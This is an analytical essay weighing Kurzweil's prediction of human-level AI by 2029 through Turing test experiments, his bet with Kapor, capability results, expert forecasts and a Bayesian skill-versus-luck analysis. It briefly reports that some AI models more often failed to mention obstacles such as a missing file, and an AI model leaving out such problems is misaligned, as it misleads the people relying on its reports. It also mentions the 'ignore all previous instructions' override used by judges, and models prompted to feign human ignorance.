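With three years left, whether AI has met the prediction depends on which version of it is checked. AI systems pass short Turing tests with ordinary judges, but none has passed the two-hour version that Kurzweil agreed to in a 2002 bet. AI proves famous theorems but fails at some of the work that educated people do every day. In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported that Kurzweil still predicts human-level AI by about 2029.

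### Short Turing tests

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego, have run some of the most careful Turing tests on language models. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54 percent of the time. This one-partner version of the test is fairly easy to pass, since any program can fool a judge who calls everyone human.

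In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used Turing's own arrangement of a judge, a human and a machine. The judges typed to both partners on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. The 284 participants were psychology students and people paid to take part online. A separate experiment with 205 people used 15-minute conversations. Judges who could not tell the difference would pick the machine about half the time.

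| System | Told to play a character? | Length | Judges who picked the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

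The test included ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak machine, and they usually could. But in almost three out of four games with GPT-4.5, they picked it as the human instead of the real person. Jones and Bergen explain this result by noting that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does.

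The models passed reliably only when the researchers told them to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without that instruction, GPT-4.5 did far worse, even though it had been told it was taking a Turing test and had to seem human. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions and that an uninstructed model would admit to being an AI. Their reply is a good answer on whether a machine can pass, but it is less satisfying on whether passing shows intelligence, because working out how to seem human is part of the task. Bergen conceded in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models may be less able to figure out what seeming human would take.

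The judges rarely tested intelligence. They made small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a human, so to pass as one, a model had to give answers that showed much less knowledge than it had. Judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told their partners to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either.

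GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 still won most of their games when the length was raised from five minutes to 15. GPT-4.5 had won 73 percent of the five-minute games, and GPT-5 won 59 percent of the longer ones. Because GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, that fall does not show that longer conversations expose a model. Llama 3.1 is a better comparison because it played both lengths. Among online participants, it won 65 percent of the five-minute games and 56 percent of the 15-minute ones, a drop small enough to be chance. The games in both experiments were shorter than the twenty minutes or so that Molly, the invented judge in Kurzweil's book, needed.

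Turing tests usually last five minutes because Turing mentioned that length. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that he mentioned it in a prediction about the machines of around 2000. He expected an average judge to have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, but he never made that the standard for passing. Kurzweil therefore has no reason to treat a five-minute pass as the event he predicted.

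### Longer and harder tests

Thirty-six people in Finland completed a test lasting 30 to 100 minutes in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models learn from much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. They also asked the model to write its own instructions for playing a human, so it had much less help from the researchers. The judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with 3 undecided, so the model passed.

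The length of these games somewhat overstates how much questioning took place. Everyone was judge and respondent at once, and the typical judge asked only five questions. With so few games, the result is also compatible with judges being right 60 percent of the time in a larger study. The researchers also told the model to match the length of the human's answers, which removed one possible clue.

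Segersven and Henttonen found that many judges assumed slang and missing commas were signs of a human, and that those who relied on language were wrong more often than right. Judges did better when they tested for known weaknesses of language models. A panel with some training might therefore do much better than these volunteers, although Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for people who used chatbots often or knew more about them.

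Machines are weaker outside typed conversation. In tests reported in *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best speech system to be human 38 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for real English speakers and 70 percent for real Chinese speakers. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests of 37 AI systems on six tasks, from conversation to guessing where a person would look in a picture. They describe the gap between people and AI as narrowing, but it is still some way from closed. Kurzweil's Turing test uses only text, so neither study counts against his prediction, but both make it harder to treat a pass as proof of general human-level ability.

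Many researchers no longer care much about the Turing test. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research center at the University of Cambridge, describes an article in Science arguing that researchers should stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a person. That may be sensible advice for measuring AI, but it can't settle Kurzweil's forecast, which he made in terms of the Turing test.

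### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil has committed himself to one precise version of the prediction. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the money going to the winner's chosen charity. The Long Now Foundation runs the bet. Kapor argued that a judge could ask about anything in human experience or imagination. He could picture a machine winning a quiz show, but doubted that one could connect ideas in new ways as people do.

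The rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) are much tougher than any of the experiments so far:

- A committee picks three judges and three human "foils". Kurzweil and Kapor, or people acting for them, each have a seat on it, and they choose the third member together.
- Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial, and a test session has at least three trials.
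- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two foils.

No judge or foil may use a computer to boost their intelligence, so a judge can't ask one chatbot to unmask another.

A machine that the judges can't tell from a human could still fail. If they ranked all four candidates at random and called the lowest one a computer, the machine would meet both conditions in 56 percent of trials, based on a count of the possible rankings. The rules don't specify how many of the three trials it must pass, so the committee's decision on this point could determine who wins the bet. This machine's chance of passing the session is 92 percent if it must pass at least one trial, 59 percent if it must pass at least two, and 18 percent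 if it must pass all three.

However, Kurzweil can call sessions before the final one in 2029 if he finds the money, although the foundation can refuse to run more than two of these early sessions. A pass in any session wins him the bet. A machine that judges find more convincing than real people, as GPT-4.5 was in the five-minute games, would also have better odds than these.

Short tests don't settle the bet because a judge with two hours can try things that don't fit into five minutes. The judge could teach the candidate an invented game and see how well it plays, or return to a childhood story after an hour and ask about details that a person would remember. A current model should not fail for lack of memory, because it can process far more text at once than two people can type in two hours. Imitating an ordinary person's ignorance and slowness for that long is probably harder, especially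 when the judge is trying to expose the imitation. Developers also train their public models to admit to being AI, so Kurzweil would need a model prepared for the test.

The evidence is mixed on Kapor's argument that a lack of lived experience would give machines away. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, however, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify a machine. The results may differ because models are trained on many descriptions of common experiences, such as falling in love, and perhaps far fewer of rock climbing.

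Kurzweil has been strict about early claims that a program has passed the Turing test. In 2014 the organizers of a London contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed after fooling a third of its judges in five-minute chats. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking, published a transcript of his own conversation with it and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

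The bet is still open, and no official session seems to have taken place. In 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a pass by the end of 2029 at 85 percent, answering a question that Barnett (2020) wrote about the bet. The same page showed a median date of May 2029 for a computer to pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. If a hard test has only about an even chance of being passed by May 2029, 85 percent by the end of that year looks too high, unless forecasters expect the bet's committee to be lenient. Still, the remaining obstacles seem to be mostly preparation and the choice of judges, and Kurzweil is more likely than not to win.

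### Any cognitive task an educated human can do

The word "any" makes the definition of AGI that Kurzweil gave Marcus in 2024 harder to meet, because one ordinary mental task that AI can't do is enough to show that the definition hasn't been met.

The strongest evidence in his favor comes from mathematics. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano then proved one case of a set of predictions from the 1980s. Very few educated people could have contributed to either proof.

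AI has also passed one of the tests its critics set. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) listed five tasks for a bet about AGI by 2029: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing long programs without bugs, and converting arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus would accept that he had lost if AI managed three. In 2024 he still predicted that AGI would not arrive by 2029. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its AI agents had converted a proof of about 15,000 pages in 24 days. This doesn't show that AI can convert every proof, but it is hard to think of a more demanding example. Of the five tasks, AI is now least likely to manage the cooking, which depends on a robot's hands as much as on its thinking.

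The evidence against Kurzweil comes from more routine work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed, without help, the research tasks its staff gave them. In October, the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that delivers models to users.

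How much these failures matter depends on whom Kurzweil means by an "educated human." A typical graduate would fail nearly all of OpenAI's tasks, so the agents do well by that standard. If Kurzweil means whatever people can do after training for a job, then agents that fail at more than half of an afternoon's assignments do not yet meet the standard. His phrase supports either reading, but the second is closer to what most people mean by AGI and to his remark in another interview about matching experts in every field.

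Coding results look similar. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its best model scored 49.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades changes to software by whether the person in charge of the project would accept them. That is a harder standard to meet than whether the program runs.

AI is worse at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research in *TASTE* (2026). The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. In a rerun that November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. More capable models were evidently no better at this skill, which ordinary researchers use every week.

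Office work also requires reporting problems honestly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported fewer improper actions than before in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. An assistant who leaves a gap in one report out of ten without saying so may create more work than one who asks for help.

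Most of these failures are shrinking quickly. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But the remaining weaknesses are often in tasks that nobody can specify well, and METR's estimate is weaker evidence of progress on those. AI had not met Kurzweil's definition by December 2026. There is a serious possibility that it will by the end of 2029, with perhaps about an even chance on the second reading.

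### What forecasters now expect

Current forecasts for AGI, or something like it, run from 2027 to about 2050. Much of the spread comes from the definitions.

| Forecaster | What must happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report 2026 | "AGI", not defined | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | An intelligence explosion begins | 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
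| Kurzweil | AI can do any cognitive task an educated human can | By 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost | 2047 to 2050 |

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score the prediction "AGI 2027". The investor Nathan Benaich, who publishes the State of AI Report, makes a set of predictions every autumn and marks them a year later. He gave last year's ten predictions two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Kurzweil gave a loose definition for his forecast, but Benaich gave none for "AGI 2027", so he could declare a hit or a miss next autumn without contradicting anything he wrote.

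An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that, after recent progress in automating AI research, the AI Futures Project now expects one to start in 2027. It could begin while AI was still poor at other educated work, because AI research consists largely of coding and experiments. The group could therefore be right about 2027 even if human-level AI arrived later than Kurzweil's date of 2029, although AI that rapidly improved itself would probably soon become good at other work too.

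Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost no educated human could do that, so an AI that met Hassabis's standard on his schedule would almost certainly have met Kurzweil's by then too.

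The panel's definition, as Lee summarizes it, requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work while costing no more than five times as much as a person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Both dates assume that AI reaches this level this century, so forecasters who think it may not would give later dates.

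The high bar and the cost limit cannot explain the whole gap. If AI matched an educated person in every mental task in 2029, few people would expect it to need another twenty years to overtake the top tenth. The panel evidently doubts Kurzweil's date more than the heads of AI companies do. Its members answered in April and May 2026, before most of the year's results in mathematics, and some would surely give earlier dates today. Company leaders can see unreleased models, but they also raise money on the promise of AGI.

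The economist Quiggin (2026) is more skeptical. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, he republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book on the singularity because he thought it already covered nearly all the claims people are making now. His subtitle, "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", refers to the old joke that fusion power is always 20 years away. The comparison fits forecasters who keep moving their dates better than it fits Kurzweil, who has kept the same date for 27 years, or Legg, who has barely moved his.

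### The book's other claims for 2029

Kurzweil's 2029 chapter describes a whole society and has only a few lines on the Turing test. Each verdict below is an estimate of how likely a claim is to be true by the end of 2029.

| Claim | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Machines have read all available literature | They have read much of the public Web and millions of books | On course |
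| Machines create significant knowledge with little or no human help | They do in mathematics and computer science | Met |
| Machines claim to be conscious, and people largely accept it | Some chatbots can be led to claim it, but there is no general acceptance | Far off |
| Many of the leading artists are machines | Nobody agrees on who the leading artists are | Too vague |
| Almost no humans work in production, farming or transportation | About a quarter of the world's workers are in farming alone | Far off |
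| Neural implants to improve memory and perception are widely available | Implants mainly treat deafness, paralysis and other medical conditions | Far off |
| Nanobots scout the bloodstream and make limited repairs | Researchers have tested tiny magnetic devices in animals | Far off |
| Life expectancy is around 120 | It is in the mid-80s in the longest-lived countries | Far off |
| Machines supply over 99 percent of all computing, counting human brains | They supply a tiny fraction by his brain figure | Far off |

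The claim about reading is on course only if "available" means available in digital form. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million different books, and by 2019 it had scanned a little over 40 million. The rest, along with most private papers, may never be digitized. But Kurzweil was right about the general idea, which few people took seriously in 1999.

The strongest evidence for the claim about new knowledge is a proof from October 2026. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refutes two assumptions that computer scientists had long relied on about how hard certain problems are. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it. People still choose most of the problems and judge whether the answers matter, so "little" human help is more accurate than "no" help.

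Even the companies that build AI models disagree about whether the models are conscious. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, while Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AIs are not conscious. Public opinion could shift quickly, but for the prediction to come true, it would have to move from open dispute to broad acceptance of AI consciousness in three years.

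The claim about total computing is far from true. Even the Colossus 2 data center is only as fast as 75,000 human brains by Kurzweil's estimate. Giving machines 99 times the computing power of the world's eight billion people would take more than ten million data centers of that size.

The prediction about life expectancy has fared even worse, because it can't come true by 2029 whatever medicine achieves before then. Only one person, Jeanne Calment of France, has a well-documented claim to have lived past 120, and she died in 1997, two years before the book came out.

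## Would a hit show skill or luck?

If AI reaches human level near 2029, the date Kurzweil named 30 years earlier, that alone would not show that his method works, though many people will conclude that it does. Equally reasonable inputs to his calculation give very different dates, and other people reached dates close to his with much less calculation.

### How far the inputs move the date

Kurzweil's hardware date depends on what a fixed sum bought at the start, how fast the brain is, and how long computing power per dollar takes to double:

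year = 1997 + doubling time × log2(brain's speed ÷ starting speed)

Kurzweil started with neural chips that performed 2 × 10^9 connection calculations per second for $2,000 in 1997. The table keeps that baseline and budget and changes the other two inputs.

| Brain's speed (calculations per second) | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2009 | 2015 | 2022 |
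| 10^14 | 2013 | 2020 | 2028 |
| 10^15 | 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 10^16 | 2019 | 2030 | 2042 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 2020 | 2032 | 2044 |
| 10^17 | 2023 | 2035 | 2048 |

The earliest date assumes a target of 10^13, which is 5,000 times the starting speed. Reaching it takes 12.3 doublings, or just over 12 years at one doubling a year. The latest date assumes 10^17, which is 50 million times the starting speed and takes 25.6 doublings, or 51 years at one every two years.

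These inputs are all reasonable. Moravec put the brain's speed at 10^13 calculations per second in 1988, and some recent estimates are above 10^17. Computing power per dollar doubled every year in the late 1990s, and Epoch AI's figures for its doubling time on graphics and AI chips since then are mostly around two years. Yet the hardware dates these inputs produce span 39 years. Adding Kurzweil's nine years for software moves the range to 2018–2057, but the nine years was also a guess, and Moravec allowed about twenty.

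The dates cluster somewhat. If every combination in the table's range were equally likely, with brain speeds spread evenly by order of magnitude, about 44 percent would put the hardware within five years of 2020. A reader in 1999 could therefore have used the method to conclude that cheap brain-speed hardware would probably arrive within decades, which many people then doubted, but not to single out 2020, let alone 2029.

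A date of this kind also depends on what the forecaster counts. Kurzweil later used computing trends to put the singularity in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that he compared human brains with the hardware produced in one year, when he should have counted all the hardware in use, though this makes little difference to the date. The more serious complaint is that the events he predicted for the early 2030s already seem disruptive enough to count as a singularity, so it is unclear why he chose the mid-2040s.

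### Whether his errors cancelled out

Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOPS, or 5 × 10^14 connection calculations per second, would probably be enough to match the brain. The doubling time for cheap graphics hardware averaged about 19 months between 1997 and 2020. Putting these numbers into the formula, separately and then together, shows how each of Kurzweil's errors changed the forecast date.

| Brain's speed | Doubling time | Hardware date |
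|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's | Kurzweil's | 2020 |
| Carlsmith's | Kurzweil's | 2015 |
| Kurzweil's | Measured | 2034 |
| Carlsmith's | Measured | 2025 |

If Carlsmith is right, Kurzweil's high estimate of the brain's computing power made his date for the hardware too late, while his short doubling time made it too early. The second error was larger, so the corrected date is about five years after his. If human-level AI arrived in 2029, it would then follow the hardware by four years instead of the nine Kurzweil allowed, and his error in that gap would have cancelled the net effect of the other two.

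Errors can cancel for reasons other than luck. Physicists often estimate a quantity by multiplying several rough guesses, expecting those that are too high to offset those that are too low. Kurzweil also deliberately chose a high estimate of the brain's computing power, which made up for part of the slowdown in chips, so he deserves some credit.

Growth in training budgets did more than cheaper chips to make the necessary computing available. Kurzweil deserves less credit for predicting that growth, because his calculation has no term for how much anyone would spend.

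### How unusual the date was

Armstrong, who organized the scoring of Kurzweil's dated predictions, had earlier studied AI forecasts in general. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The dates often differed by fifty years, and experts' forecasts looked much like everyone else's.

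In the best-known finding, 21 of the 62 expert forecasts put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts. One explanation is that predicting AI in about twenty years makes it seem worth working on now, and forecasters can expect to finish the current stage of their careers before anyone can check the prediction.

Kurzweil's 30 years was outside that range, so he didn't give the most popular answer, but he was very close to the middle of the distribution. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the collection with duplicates and doubtful entries removed, which left 65 predictions with a median of 30 years ahead. Using Armstrong's interpretation of the predictions, the median date was 2030 both before and after the cleaning. Eight futurists in the collection made their predictions before 2000, and AI Impacts puts their median date at 2031.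 Someone in 1999 who copied a typical futurist, without considering the brain or the price of chips, would have given a date only two years from Kurzweil's.

The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge had made a similar forecast in 1993. He said it would be surprising if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and based this largely on the steady progress of computer hardware.

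The collection doesn't represent opinion accurately, though. People with exciting views are more likely to publish them, and AI researchers make more predictions than outsiders do. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that this could make the combined forecasts perhaps decades too early. The way researchers collect predictions can add to the bias. For example, AI Impacts (2015) notes that the collection includes Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor, as a prediction that AI would arrive by 2029, but leaves out Kapor's prediction that it wouldn't. Kurzweil is also in the collection himself, and some of the later forecasters had probably read him.

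Another popular theory is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, but the data don't show that they usually do. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted date. The theory does fit Kurzweil well. He was about 50 when the book came out, and an American man of that age could expect to live roughly another 28 years. His wish to live long enough is a reason to examine his argument closely.

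Armstrong and Sotala also compared the whole collection with 15 forecasts that had already failed, found them similar, and concluded that recent forecasts probably shared the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that the comparison is biased. If equal numbers of people in every decade predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, the ten-year forecasts will fail first, so failed forecasts should cover shorter periods than forecasts in general. If the two groups look alike, people must have changed how they forecast. The objection is correct, so the old failures are weaker evidence about Kurzweil's chances than Armstrong and Sotala thought.

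### What experts expected around 2000

Kurzweil often says that he was nearly alone in 1999. His main evidence is a meeting at Stanford University, which he has described in different ways. In Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, from late 2016, he said that Stanford had held a conference on his "startling claim", where a poll found that experts expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years, if it came at all, and a quarter said never. He gave much the same figures a year later in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. But in a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, he said that several hundred AI experts had attended in 2000, that about 80 percent agreed AGI would be reached, and that they thought it would take a hundred years.

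The event that best fits his description is a symposium on 1 April 2000, organized by Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, an announcement Zero Powers (2000) posted to a mailing list, describes it as free and open to the public. The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, an attendee's report written four days later, puts the crowd at 700 to 800 and doesn't mention a poll. According to that report, Hofstadter admitted stacking the panel with people receptive to the idea of machine minds.

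The speakers weren't talking about hundreds of years either. In organism.earth's transcript, *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, Moravec said his robots would need several decades to develop, "about the same time scale as the speakers have all been talking about", and suggested thirty or forty years. Kurzweil may be remembering a show of hands that the report left out, or a different meeting. If he means this one, the people polled were whoever came to a free Saturday event, and calling them several hundred AI experts exaggerates their expertise.

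Better records from the period support a milder version of his story. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* covered a conference at Carnegie Mellon University in October 2000, where most of the speakers expected computers to match or surpass human reasoning within 50 years. Kurzweil gave the date as 2030. Raj Reddy, who founded the university's Robotics Institute, said none of it would happen because society would not invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities. Reddy was wrong about AI spending, but he was right that progress would depend on investment, which Kurzweil's calculation left out.

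Surveys gave later dates than Kurzweil did. In 2005, 26 contributors to reports on new technologies gave a median of 2085 for machines functionally equivalent to the brain, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*. Few of them worked on AI. In 2006, participants at a Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years of the field answered a question about when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that 41 percent said more than 50 years and 41 percent said never. Many participants may have been students, and some may have thought the question included consciousness.

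Kurzweil has summarized the Dartmouth poll as a consensus that human-level AI was 50 years away, which makes the participants sound more optimistic than they were. He says experts have moved steadily towards his forecast, with their estimates falling from hundreds of years in 2000 to 50 in 2006 and 20 to 30 in 2017. The poll suggests that this shift began later than he says.

In 2018, Kurzweil still expected human-level AI sooner than most specialists did. That year, for a book, the writer Martin Ford asked 23 leading figures in AI to guess when it would arrive, and 18 did. Kurzweil's guess of 2029 was the earliest, the next was 2036, and the latest was 2200, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Even in 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, though by a stricter definition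 than Kurzweil's.

A hit would therefore look impressive compared with the surveys but unremarkable compared with the published forecasts. The surveys are better for judging whether Kurzweil knew something that specialists didn't, and the published forecasts are better for judging whether he needed his method to get the date.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Applied to a forecaster who scores a hit, it says:

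odds of skill afterwards = odds of skill before × (chance that a skilled forecaster hits ÷ chance that an unskilled one hits)

As an illustration, suppose a forecast counts as a hit if human-level AI arrives within five years of the predicted date, which for Kurzweil is an 11-year window from 2024 to 2034. Suppose also that a skilled forecaster scores a hit half the time, while an unskilled one, who picks a year at random from the next hundred, does so 11 percent of the time. One hit then multiplies the odds that the forecaster is skilled by 0.5 ÷ 0.11, or about 4.5.

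Someone who gave Kurzweil a 10 percent chance of being skilled before the hit (odds of 1 to 9) should raise that to about 34 percent afterwards. Someone who started at 50 percent should go up to 82 percent. Both should think skill much more likely than before, but still be unsure.

Most of the disagreement about Kurzweil is about the 11 percent. Unskilled forecasters don't pick years at random, and the result changes a lot if they choose years the way other people did.

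| How an unskilled forecaster chooses | Chance of a hit | One hit multiplies the odds by | A 10% chance of skill becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any year in the next century | 11% | 4.5 | 34% |
| Like people who publish a date | 25% | 2 | 18% |
| Like experts in a survey | 5% | 10 | 53% |

The 25 and 5 percent are guesses, chosen to reflect how common dates near 2029 were in each group.

Misses also affect the odds that a forecaster is skilled. In the first version of the example, a skilled forecaster misses 50 percent of the time and an unskilled one 89 percent, so each miss multiplies the odds of skill by 0.56. One hit and three misses multiply them by about 0.8, leaving them slightly lower than at the start. Kurzweil has at least three misses of more than five years, including brain-speed hardware for $4,000, self-driving cars on highways, and life expectancy. A defender could reasonably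 reply that someone may be a good judge of AI and a poor judge of medicine, but the hardware miss is harder to set aside because the 2029 forecast was based on the hardware prediction.

People also tend to notice forecasters after their forecasts come true. If twenty unskilled forecasters each have an 11 percent chance of being right, the probability that at least one succeeds is 90 percent, so finding one who did is not evidence of skill. This objection applies less to Kurzweil because his 2029 date was famous long before anyone could check it. A stronger objection in his case is that people select among his own predictions. Few now quote the 2019 chapter on virtual touch, but if that had come true and AI had stalled, they might be quoting it instead of his Turing test prediction.

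### Why bold forecasters are sometimes right

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, who study management, argue that correctly predicting an extreme outcome can be a sign of poor judgment. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), they derive this from a model of forecasting and find the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in economists' forecasts for the Wall Street Journal. Forecasters who give too much weight to a hunch often predict extremes and are occasionally right, while cautious forecasters stay near the average and rarely predict an extreme even when one is coming. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* mentions the economist Sohn, who ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters in the two periods before his celebrated success.

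Kurzweil's record looks a little like this, because his 1999 book predicts dramatic change in almost every field it covers, and much of it didn't happen on time. But the comparison is limited, because the economists in the newspaper's survey forecast the same few quantities repeatedly, so a run of bad ranks is strong evidence about their skill. The first arrival of human-level AI is a single event, and Kurzweil published his reasoning, which can be judged separately from the outcome.

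### The case for skill

The best argument for skill is that Kurzweil explained how human-level AI would come about, and part of his explanation was right. He correctly predicted that falling computing costs would make large neural networks practical and that machines would get much of their knowledge by reading. Armstrong and Sotala, who are generally severe about AI forecasts, list his 1999 book among the few that broke the problem into parts or built a model instead of relying on intuition. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examine his predictions as a case study in a later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), and conclude that models do better than expert judgment. They call the accuracy of his predictions for 2009 surprisingly good, though they say his poor assessment of his own record casts some doubt on his later predictions.

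Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable, but nobody can say when an insight will come, and they give the Riemann hypothesis as an example. An argument from computing power to AI therefore works only if no great insight is missing. Kurzweil never proved that AI was mostly grind, but he bet on it when many specialists disagreed, and the bet has gone well.

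His forecast about AI also had less precedent in existing technology than some of his other successes. IEEE Spectrum credits him with predicting in 1990 that portable computers would connect people to networks of libraries and information services, but asks how much of this was already visible. France's Minitel system had millions of users by 1990. In 1999 there was no comparable example of a machine that had learned to converse by reading. Neural networks could read handwritten cheques, and most AI researchers were working on other methods.

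Kurzweil has kept his date at 2029, a consistency his admirers emphasize. This shows that he wasn't postponing it to keep it twenty years away, but a calculated date should change when its inputs do. In 2005 he halved his estimate of the brain's computing power. Improvement in ordinary processors then slowed, and he later described the goal as AGI instead of passing the Turing test. The date didn't change, which suggests that the calculation no longer determined it.

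He also remembers his earlier forecast as more precise than it was. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that his first book put the event between the early 2020s and the late 2030s, but the book's range extended to 2070.

### The case for luck

Kurzweil's preferred route to AI was to study the brain and copy its methods. Moravec told the Stanford audience that this was the main difference between them, since he himself expected machine intelligence to grow out of robotics. Neither route produced the language models of the 2020s. If AGI arrives in 2029 through those models, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but partly wrong about the method. He did describe training neural networks and having them read, but in 1999 he gave brain scanning at least as much weight.

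Armstrong and his colleagues propose a useful check for forecasts based on trends, which is to ask whether the prediction would still hold if history had gone slightly differently in ways the model ignores. They think Moore's law passes, provided that there is a market economy and no great catastrophe. The date for human-level AI is less robust. If video games had never become popular, nobody would have sold millions of cheap graphics cards, and the researchers who trained AlexNet on two of them in 2012 might have waited years for something as good. Kurzweil would say that another kind of parallel chip would have taken their place, as his law of accelerating returns implies. Perhaps it would, but the law gives no timing, and a delay of six or seven years would be enough to make his forecast miss.

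The economist John Quiggin had a lower opinion of Kurzweil's work from the start. Writing as John Q (2005) in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he said that *The Singularity Is Near* had a "high nonsense to signal ratio". He was especially unimpressed by Kurzweil's claim that daily pills had kept his biological age at 40 for 15 years, because the jacket photograph showed a man in his early fifties. But he took the appeal to Moore's law seriously and thought the rest of the argument depended on it. Seven years later, in *Singularity review repost*, Quiggin (2012) republished his review and saw little need to change it.

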